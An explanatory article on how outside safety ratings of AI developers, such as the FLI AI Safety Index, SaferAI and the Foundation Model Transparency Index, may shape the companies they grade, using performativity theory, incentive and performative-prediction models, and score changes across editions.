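# How published safety ratings change the AI developers they rate

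## What AI safety ratings are and how a rating can change what it rates

An AI safety rating is a grade or score that an outside body publishes for how an AI company handles safety or how much it discloses about its practices. Some are called scorecards or indexes. The rated companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They build large general-purpose AI models, and much of their safety work happens out of public view. Academics and nonprofits began grading them in 2023, and by the end of 2026 at least half a dozen ratings were in circulation.

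Most raters want to describe companies accurately and also hope that companies will respond to the grades. A company can respond by becoming safer or by doing only what raises its score. If a government or a large customer ties contracts or legal duties to a grade, a small change in score can also have serious consequences for the company. Finance has a long history of this, with governments writing credit ratings into financial rules and later removing some of them. How far that history applies to AI depends on what the AI ratings measure and who might act on them.

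### The main ratings

The best-known AI safety rating is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on matters ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to their positions on AI laws.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has a narrower focus. It rates safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives its scores for twelve companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which began at Stanford University, covers only what companies tell the public about their training data, computing power, tests and users.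 Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies. AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who listed actions that would improve safety and checked public information to see which companies took them.

Two newer ratings grade models rather than the companies that develop them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranked four models by how well their safeguards held up under attack. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026).

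| Rating | What it covers | Evidence | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI AI Safety Index | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results, a company survey | Letter grades and a number from 0 to 4.3 |
| SaferAI | 12 companies' safety frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | The text of the framework alone | 0 to 100% |
| FMTI | 13 companies' disclosures | Companies' own transparency reports; the team's searches for the six that it had to research itself | 0 to 100 |
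| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety actions, in weighted categories | Public information | Percentages |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | 4 models' safeguards against misuse | Automated attacks under identical conditions | Estimated cost to an attacker |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models' responses to harmful and harmless requests | Five sets of tests | One composite score |

These ratings rank developers differently. SaferAI scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They say Meta's framework spelled out more commitments than Google DeepMind's, which left more to discretion, and SaferAI gave no credit for research or model documentation outside the framework. IBM, which scored 95 on the FMTI, the highest score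 in that index's history, does not appear in the FLI or SaferAI ratings.

The raters are fairly frank about the limits of their numbers. Stein-Perlman (2025) called the scores and weights on AI Lab Watch "largely judgment calls" and, when announcing a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers". A reader of the post asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI's percentages have a clearer basis, since the criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the top score, 34%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach only 51%. But SaferAI checks whether a commitment appears in a company's framework, and cannot tell whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues give the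 example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual documentation.

A model rating avoids that problem because the rater can test the product directly, but it has other limits. A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on a test of harmful requests, so Artificial Analysis also counts how often a model answers harmless ones. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model may withstand the attacks in the test and fall to others. No test of a model can show whether staff can report a danger without losing their jobs, or who in the company can stop a release. FLI's company scores, in turn, do not certify how safely any individual model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The two kinds of rating overlap. The Center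 for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ranks models on a dashboard that it launched in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, and FLI uses CAIS benchmark results as part of its company grades.

### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI's procedure starts with indicators, the individual items on which it scores a company. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). An indicator can be as concrete as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model, or as broad as whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Thirty-five indicators carry over from the previous edition, and the two new ones concern major safety incidents and military use.

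Next, FLI chooses the companies based on a public leaderboard of model capability and on continued investment. It includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Then its staff gather evidence, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for this edition. Most of it is public: technical documents, policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press investigations. A 35-question survey fills some of the gaps, such as those on whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company earns some credit just for cooperating with the rater.

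Seven reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance, receive the evidence in sheets. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, so in principle every company could get an A. FLI converts the letters to the American grade-point scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

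Anthropic's domain grades show the arithmetic. They were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, and their mean is 2.55. FLI's published score is 2.66, with an overall C+. The gap arises because the averages behind the letters carry decimals, and the letters seem to round down. (FLI does not apply the rounding quite consistently: OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.)

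The design of FLI's rating affects how a company might raise its grade. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Rising one letter in Information Sharing therefore adds about 0.17 to the overall score, the same as rising one letter in Existential Safety, and publishing more documents is surely easier than learning to control a superhuman system. But reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a company cannot easily calculate how much any one indicator affects its grade. A company can calculate this for SaferAI's rating, because SaferAI publishes the weight of all 65 criteria.

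FLI also concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume they tell the truth. So a company that describes its practices well can look much the same on an evidence sheet as one that has good practices.

### Performativity

Social scientists use the word "performativity" for the way a description can change what it describes. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" in the 1950s for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as an apology or a bet. The sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied it to financial markets. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) distinguishes several strengths of performativity. It is "generic" when people such as traders or regulators use an economic model in practice, and "effective" when their use of the model affects what happens.

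In effective performativity, using a model can make the world more like the model or less like it. MacKenzie calls the first effect "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who wrote about beliefs that validate themselves (money is money because people treat it as such). The second is called counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford insist in *Counterperformativity* that people's use of the model must create the facts that contradict it, so a model's failure to fit is not enough.

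Both could happen with AI ratings. Suppose that a rater gives company A a higher safety grade than company B, and that the best safety researchers choose their employers by these grades. If they leave B for A, the ranking becomes more accurate because people relied on it, which would be a Barnesian effect. Now suppose that a rater gives points for a published whistleblowing policy because companies with such a policy have tended to be places where staff can speak up. If every company then has its lawyers write one, the policy no longer separates open companies from closed ones. The indicator has become less informative through its use, which would be a counterperformative effect. The lawyers' work is an example of teaching to the rating, which is effort that raises the score without a matching gain in the safety the score stands for.

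These cases are hypothetical, though the second has some factual basis. FLI's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with their policies. This finding does not show whether any rating contributed to the mismatch.

MacKenzie says that an authoritative model cannot make just anything true. His main example is the 1973 Black–Scholes–Merton model, which prices options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. He argues that if its formula had been wrong by half, the people using it would have lost money and dropped it. But a safety rating that is too favorable to a company could stand for years if no accident exposes it, which is a reason to expect counterperformative effects to last longer for safety ratings than in an options market.

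The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Performativity*, objects that the sociologists' use of the term blurs the difference between causing something and constituting it. When FLI's panel awards a company a C+, the award constitutes the company's grade and needs no further evidence, but a claim that the grade led the company to appoint a risk officer is causal and does need evidence. For AI ratings, a performative effect is best understood in the causal sense, as a change that the rating causes in the company or in how others treat it. *Why performativity limits credit rating reform* (2019) makes a causal claim of this kind about finance, that credit ratings shape the risks they are supposed only to describe.

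According to *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), such effects also require a credible description, legitimate proponents and a receptive setting. AI raters differ a good deal on these conditions. A panel of well-known professors carries more authority than one person's website, whatever the quality of the research behind either.

### Who might act on a grade

Raters most often mention reputation as the way ratings influence companies. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to respond to public assessment particularly where their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. FLI's grades do get public attention, with coverage in newspapers and magazines from the *Financial Times* to *The New Yorker*. But fear of embarrassment may only motivate companies near the bottom of a ranking. The five FMTI companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum,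 an industry body, all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low place but have little reason to seek a high one. They infer this from the rankings, without direct evidence of the companies' motives.

Staff, job applicants and customers could respond to a poor grade by going elsewhere. Artificial Analysis built its index to help customers choose a model. A business that puts an AI model into its own product takes on some of the developer's risks, so it has more reason than a casual user to read the details of a rating. Investors may treat a poor score as a sign of future lawsuits or regulation.

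Lawmakers can take ideas from a rating or attach consequences to it. Wan and colleagues report that the first FMTI, in 2023, fed into the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and into a bill in the US Congress. The index supplied ideas about what companies should disclose, but no company's legal position depended on its score. FAR.AI proposes that governments could require its minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI. Writers on finance use the term "mechanical reliance" for rules that attach consequences to a rating automatically, without any separate judgment. MacKenzie's work suggests that this matters because a model built into procedures can have effects even if the people using them doubt the model or have never heard of it.

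A rating can also affect a company less obviously, by helping employees who already want it to change. The rating gives them a specific request to make and evidence that a competitor has managed it. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for each of 780 company-criterion pairs. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index lists steps by which each company could improve its score "with relatively modest effort", although one of them, ending the power of OpenAI's leadership to overrule its own safety advisers, seems to require more than that.

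Raters are usually hopeful when they explain why ratings should work. In an early rating, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, fifteen academics and other experts scored six companies' policies to encourage a "race to the top". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has promoted the same phrase in FLI material. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In FLI's announcement of the first edition, he said the aim was to give a clear public picture of where the companies stand.

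Tegmark blamed the poor grades on a lack of regulation, which lets competition override safety (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Tegmark saw the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). If competition is that strong, grades may do little to change what companies do directly, and would mainly be useful for persuading voters and legislators. A rating could then succeed even if no company's score rose until a law was passed.

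### Three outcomes to tell apart

When a company's score goes up, the rating may have led the company to reduce the danger from its models, or to get better at detecting it, when it would not have done so otherwise. Or the rating may have improved only the score: the company writes the policy or fills in the survey, but the danger stays the same, or grows if the work takes people away from tasks that earn no points.

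The rating may also have had no effect. Companies have other reasons to change, and FLI notes that several of them published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Scores can also change when companies do nothing, because raters revise their methods. The FMTI team changed its indicators for 2025, and SaferAI, which once assessed all of a company's public documents, now assesses only the company's safety framework. MacKenzie warns that when a market shifts in the expected direction after people adopt a model, the shift is consistent with performativity but does not prove it, and the same caution applies to ratings. Showing that a rating had any effect requires a comparison with companies or practices that nobody rated, and showing that the effect was on safety also requires a measure of safety that does not count toward the rating.

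## Theory: what models predict when the rated party responds

Economists and computer scientists have modelled how people and companies respond to being measured. They did not design these models for AI safety ratings, so only some of each model's assumptions fit AI companies.

### Rewarding one task among several

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which either side can be right. An agent (the teacher) divides effort among several tasks, and a principal (the school) pays for measured performance on some of them but can't measure the rest. If the tasks compete for the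 same hours, a larger reward for the measured task pulls effort away from the unmeasured ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 100 units of effort to spend on safety. It spends m units on practices that the rating covers and u units on practices that it leaves out. Its total safety is √m + √u, so each extra unit in either area helps less than the one before. With no rating, the company splits its effort 50/50, and each part contributes 7.07, for a total of 14.14. After the rating appears, the company moves to a 90/10 split. The rated part rises to 9.49, and anyone who reads only the score sees a gain of about a third. But the unrated part falls to 3.16, and total safety falls to 12.65.

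A rating may also lead the company to spend more on safety overall. If total effort grows to 130 and the company splits it 110/20, safety comes to 10.49 + 4.47 = 14.96, up from 14.14 before the rating. An even split of 130 would give 16.12, so the rating can distort the company's effort and still make it safer. At a 90/10 ratio, total effort has to grow by a quarter, to 125, to bring safety back to 14.14. The score goes up in all of these cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one has happened.

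The result also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. Suppose safety requires both, so that it equals √m × √u and neglecting either entirely brings it to zero. Then 50/50 gives 50, 90/10 gives 30, and 110/20 gives 46.9, so the same 30% increase in effort no longer makes up for the distortion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a home contractor. The customer can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without careful work, and the contractor can shift effort freely, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. The proof assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so the contractor will do some careful work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality would shift all of that effort to finishing on time.

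Their formula for the best reward on the measured task, when the agent works on both tasks and nobody can measure the second, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder work on one makes further work on the other. The denominator accounts for the agent's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²). The best reward is smaller when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

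A safety rating probably includes some indicators that help a company with unrated work and others that take time away from it. If a company builds tools to test its models for dangerous capabilities because a rater asks for the results, its staff can use the same tools for tests that no rater sees. If the same staff spend a month drafting policy documents, they have less time for everything else.

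The assumption that much of the work is invisible fits AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews several earlier attempts to score the companies and concludes that all of them were limited by a lack of information about internal practices. The assumption that companies do some safety work without any reward also seems right, though perhaps they do not do enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. If AI companies start from too little effort, a rating that raises total safety effort does more good.

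Other assumptions fit less well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal chooses the size of the reward. FLI pays companies nothing, and the value of a good grade depends on how much customers, staff and lawmakers care about it. If companies start to neglect unrated work, FLI can only change what it grades, because it cannot weaken the incentive.

AI companies can also hire more people, so effort on rated practices need not reduce effort on unrated ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could similarly have a compliance team deal with the raters while its researchers carry on as before.

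The worked example counts all effort on rated practices as useful, which favors ratings. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. A company that publishes a policy and then ignores it raises its score in much the same way.

### When a rating changes what it predicts

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent decides once how to divide the work, but AI raters grade developers repeatedly. FLI published editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, so most of the companies in the latest edition had already seen an earlier grade. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens over repeated rounds when each prediction affects the outcome.

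One of their examples is a bank that predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. The bank charges more interest to applicants it thinks are risky, which makes them more likely to default. If θ is the bank's prediction rule, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people act on that rule. Ordinary statistics treats D as fixed, but here it changes with θ, so a rule that fitted the old data may fit badly once the bank uses it.

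Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals a rater might have. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the cases it produces, so refitting it on data from D(θ) gives θ again. A rule is optimal if no other rule would have a lower average error when each rule is measured on the cases it produces.

An invented example shows how ratings can become stable. Suppose a company's safety, after everyone has responded to its rating, equals 1 + 0.5 × rating. The rater starts at 0, observes a safety of 1, and publishes a rating of 1. That rating raises safety to 1.5, so the next rating is 1.5, the one after is 1.75, and the ratings settle at 2. A rating of 2 is correct because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, although the company's safety would be only 1 if nobody responded to ratings. With other coefficients, the ratings may not settle.

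| Safety after the response | Successive ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5 × rating | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 + 1 × rating | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 every time |
| 1 + 1.5 × rating | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Rises faster and faster |
| 1 − 0.5 × rating | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| 1 − 1.5 × rating | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 | Swings more and more widely |

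A negative coefficient would mean that a company relaxes after a good grade and works harder after a bad one. Whether the coefficient is positive or negative, the ratings settle only if its absolute value is less than 1.

Perdomo and colleagues' general condition is ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that D(θ) can move per unit change in θ, γ is how sharply the error curves upward around the best rule, and β is how quickly the error's slope changes with the rule or the data. For squared error, γ and β are equal, which gives the limit of 1 in the table. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that each refit reduces the error on the current data, and that this reduction must exceed the disturbance the new rule causes.

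On a scale with a top and a bottom, such as FLI's 0 to 4.3, a rating that keeps rising or falling eventually stops at one end. Suppose a company's safety equals 1.5 × its current rating − 1, and its next rating equals the safety the rater observes. A company rated 2 stays there. A company that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.15, then 2.23, then 2.34, and eventually reaches the top. One that starts at 1.9 moves to 1.85, then 1.78, then 1.66, and eventually reaches the bottom. Two nearly identical companies end up at opposite ends of the scale, although the rater only reported what it observed.

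Cut-offs can also keep predictions from settling. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists. A company might behave like this if it worked hard on safety whenever its rating was below a buyer's pass mark and stopped once it passed. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps in outcome are common because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Tying a contract to a grade could therefore make the grade less steady.

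Even when ratings settle, they may not settle on the value with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads when the forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The forecast is stable at 75%, where it matches the true chance. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83%, even though the true chance is then only 77%. Its error is slightly smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. By the same logic, a rater who cared only about accuracy could have smaller errors with companies that are predictably reckless than with companies that are hard to judge.

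The gap between a stable and an optimal rule is small when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the error changes with the data. The gap can be very large when people respond more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which ε is more than half the limit for settling, and the predictions settle on the value with the largest error.

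One point that carries over to AI ratings is that these effects do not require anyone to cheat. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that sends drivers down the fastest road until it is congested, though none of the drivers is trying to manipulate the app. Similarly, a high grade that attracts customers and researchers could change a company even if its managers never look at the rating.

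The main difficulty is that a bank eventually finds out which borrowers default, while an AI rater has no comparable outcome to learn from. FLI's reviewers judge similar evidence in the next edition. Their grades for a company could settle on a value that reviewers keep agreeing on, whether or not it matches how dangerous the company is.

A steady score is also hard to interpret. FLI gave Anthropic 2.64 in the summer of 2025 and 2.66 a year later. The rating may have already settled, but the scores would look the same if Anthropic had ignored it. FLI also increased the number of indicators from 30 to 37 between the two ratings, so the scores do not measure quite the same thing.

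In the basic model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the world reacts to each new rule as if it were the first. But AI companies keep the staff they hired and the policies they wrote in response to earlier grades, which only extended versions of the model allow for. To find an optimal rule, a rater would also have to learn how companies respond to many different ratings, and FLI cannot try out several grading schemes on the same nine companies.

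Finally, AI raters want to influence companies as well as make accurate predictions about them. Wan and colleagues count their transparency index among the "mechanisms used to shape AI companies". Another example from Kehrenberg and colleagues is a closer parallel. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. The districts hope these predictions will turn out wrong, and a rater who gives a company a D presumably also hopes the company will do better than the grade predicts.

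### Manso's model of credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, imagines a rating agency that has no conflicts of interest and wants only to be accurate. He finds that accuracy alone may not determine what rating a company should get, because of a loop with four steps:

1. **The rating sets the interest rate.** Lenders charge less when the rating is high. Some of them write this into the loan as a rating trigger, a clause that changes the payments when the rating falls to a stated level. In a survey by the rating agency Moody's in 2002, 87.5% of firms reported having rating triggers. The same thing happens without a clause when a company has to replace short-term loans at whatever rate lenders now ask.
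2. **The interest rate sets the default decision.** The company's cash flow varies at random. Its owners keep paying while the company is worth keeping and default when cash flow falls to a certain threshold. The more interest they owe, the higher that threshold is.
3. **The default decision sets the accurate rating.** Each rating stands for a range of default probabilities over a given period. If the owners will give up earlier, default is more likely and the accurate rating is lower.
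4. **The new rating sets a new interest rate**, and the loop starts again.

The loop reaches equilibrium when the rating policy and the owners' threshold are consistent with each other. Manso proves that at least one such equilibrium exists, and there can be several. In the "soft" equilibrium, ratings are higher, interest is lower and the company is less likely to default than in the "tough" one. Ratings are accurate in both, because they match the default risk they help to create.

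In a much simplified version with three grades, a company owes interest of 5 at grade A, 7 at grade B and 9 at grade C. An accurate agency gives an A if the company earns at least 2 more than it owes, a B if it can pay but earns less than 2 more, and a C if it cannot pay.

| Current grade | Interest | Margin if earnings are 7.1 | Accurate grade | Margin if earnings are 6.9 | Accurate grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
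| A | 5 | 2.1 | A | 1.9 | B |
| B | 7 | 0.1 | B | −0.1 | C |
| C | 9 | −1.9 | C | −2.1 | C |

If the company earns 7.1, any of the three grades is accurate once the agency has given it, but if it earns 6.9, only a C is accurate. So a company with an A whose earnings fall from 7.1 to 6.9 drops to a B, cannot pay the higher interest that comes with a B, and ends up with a C. If its interest had stayed at 5, the same loss would have lowered its rating by only one grade.

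In Manso's model, a small shock can cause a large downgrade by removing every equilibrium except the tough one. Manso also describes an unstable soft equilibrium. If the agency becomes slightly stricter, the owners plan to default slightly earlier, which makes the agency stricter still, and this can continue until the company defaults immediately. Standard and Poor's, another rating agency, called this a "credit-cliff dynamic", and economists have looked for such cliffs in market data.

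In Manso's numerical base case, there are two ratings and the company's cash flow tends to return to a long-run average of 1. After tax, the company pays 0.75 at the higher rating and 1.3 at the lower one, so at the lower rating it owes more than it normally earns. Bankruptcy destroys 20% of its value. Manso finds three equilibria for this same company. The present value of bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the company's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

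Some companies do not face this danger. There is only one equilibrium if a company's interest does not depend on its rating, or if its cash flow follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random process with no tendency to return to an average. With a single equilibrium, small shocks change ratings only gradually.

Rating agencies have struggled with how to handle the loop. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard and Poor's explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate. But he criticises the stress tests that Moody's introduced, which check whether a company would survive if its triggers went off. A company can fail that test and still be safe as long as nobody downgrades it, so downgrading it for failing could cause a default that would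 not otherwise happen. He suggests that a small fee from the rated company would give the agency a reason to prefer the soft equilibrium, though fees can also bias an agency.

For AI companies, the loop would need a step in which a bad grade makes a company less safe. This could happen if safety researchers avoided a company with an F, or if the company lost customers and had less money for safety. But a bad grade could also push a company to improve, and then the loop would tend to correct itself instead of splitting companies into two groups. An FLI grade also does not trigger any payment, so the first step of the loop is weak unless a buyer or a law strengthens it.

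If that happened, the way the buyer combined different ratings would matter. Manso shows that when interest depends on the lower of two ratings, only the tough equilibrium remains, and when it depends on the higher one, only the soft equilibrium does. Both rules are common in finance. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that he cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. AI raters disagree a good deal, so requiring a company to pass every rating would be far harsher than requiring it to pass one.

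Manso's preference for soft ratings is harder to apply to safety ratings. He takes the company's cash flow as given, so a tough rating can only do harm, but safety ratings are meant to change what companies do. Manso says that if owners could change cash flow through their investments, the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better.

### Hiding or randomising the criteria

If companies work only on what a rater rewards, the rater could keep them uncertain about what that is. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for keeping the content of civil service exams secret, so that knowledge would be "of equal necessity in relation to every part" of the syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy is worthwhile.

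Ederer and colleagues start from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model but assume that the principal can measure both tasks and wants a balance between them. The agent finds one task easier than the other, and only the agent knows which. If the principal announces equal rewards, the agent does only the easier task. The principal cannot fix this by offering a higher reward for the harder task, because the principal does not know which task that is. They prove that if pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, no menu of announced contracts for the agent to choose from gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

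The principal can do better by making the weights random. It announces two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and says that a coin toss will decide which applies. A risk-averse agent will hedge by working on both tasks. Suppose effort on one task is 20% more burdensome than on the other, the reward rate is 1, and only the task that wins the toss counts. By Ederer and colleagues' formulas, an agent with a risk aversion of 1 puts about 71% of the effort into the easier task, and one with a risk aversion of 4 puts in about 55%. If the principal instead announced equal rewards for the two tasks, both agents would put all their effort into the easier one.

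Secrecy exposes the agent to the risk of the coin toss, so the principal has to pay the agent more. The extra pay is not worthwhile if the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent finds both equally hard, if the agent hardly minds risk, or if the principal does not care much about balance between the tasks. Secrecy works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the measurements contain little noise. Under the most favorable conditions, the principal does almost as well as if it knew how hard the agent finds each task.

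If Ederer and colleagues' model applies, companies should spread their effort more evenly over FLI's indicators, whose weights they cannot know, than over SaferAI's criteria, whose weights are public. A rater could also examine a random selection of practices in depth each year. Ederer and colleagues find that rewarding a random subset of many tasks has effects similar to those of unknown weights and requires less monitoring.

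The case for secrecy is weaker when everyone can see which of two rated items is harder, because the rater can openly give that item more weight. With other items, such as two safety tests, the company may know better than any outsider which takes less effort. Secrecy also works only among practices that the rater can observe. In the √m + √u example, it could lead the company to spread m more sensibly over the rated practices, but it would not increase u.

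It is hard to say how much AI companies dislike this kind of risk. A large company might not mind an unpredictable grade, though it probably would if a major contract depended on it. Unlike an employer, FLI does not have to compensate companies for the risk, but companies can refuse to cooperate. Hidden criteria would also make it harder for companies to learn what to fix and for readers to check the score. A government that used hidden criteria to award contracts could expect complaints from the losing bidders.

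A rater can also publish its criteria and rely less on the ones that are easy to manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) compares a rater who commits in advance to a way of using the data with one who makes the best use of whatever data arrive. Without commitment, the rater ends up at a fixed point, much like a stable prediction. A rater who commits to responding less strongly to the data does better, because companies then have less reason to distort them. That commitment is hard to keep once the data are in and seem to deserve more weight.

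Frankel and Kartik also cite Braverman and Garg, who study decisions with two outcomes, such as pass or fail. Braverman and Garg argue that some randomness in who passes can make these decisions more accurate and reduce the burden of manipulation. A buyer of AI could, for example, give companies just below its pass mark some chance of winning a contract and not guarantee one to companies just above it. A small change in score would then change a company's chances only slightly, but the buyer would sometimes choose the company with the lower score.

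## What happened after AI companies were scored: before-and-after evidence

Two ratings of AI companies have run long enough to show how scores changed after the first edition. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has appeared three times since October 2023. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 to 58 in seven months, then fell to 41 in the third edition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The top company's grade has hardly changed, while most other companies' grades have gone up and down.

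Six companies appear in every edition of the FMTI.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Mean of all companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

On average, the six companies are more open than they were in 2023, but only because AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the lowest scores that year, improved. The other four averaged 45 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI scored highest of the six in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

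### Why transparency scores rose in 2024

The FMTI team kept the same 100 indicators and scoring standard in 2024, so a change in the test can't explain the rise. But the team changed how it gathered evidence. In 2023 it searched for public information itself, while in 2024 it asked 19 developers to report on every indicator, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). On average, these developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. Without those disclosures, the mean would have been about 44. The other seven points or so of the rise could come from information the 2023 search missed, documents companies published between the two editions, or the different mix of companies.

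The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, with individual gains ranging from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs. The team assessed AI21 Labs on the same model both times, so its gain did not come from a new product. During the process, AI21 Labs published its first model card (a document that describes a model's properties and limits) for that model.

Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported which chips it had used, how long training took, and the resulting energy use and emissions. The public learned very little from other disclosures. OpenAI gained its one extra point by explaining that it had withdrawn its detector for AI-written text because the detector was inaccurate. The average score for disclosures about data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the developers in the 2024 edition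 used no outside workers and said so.

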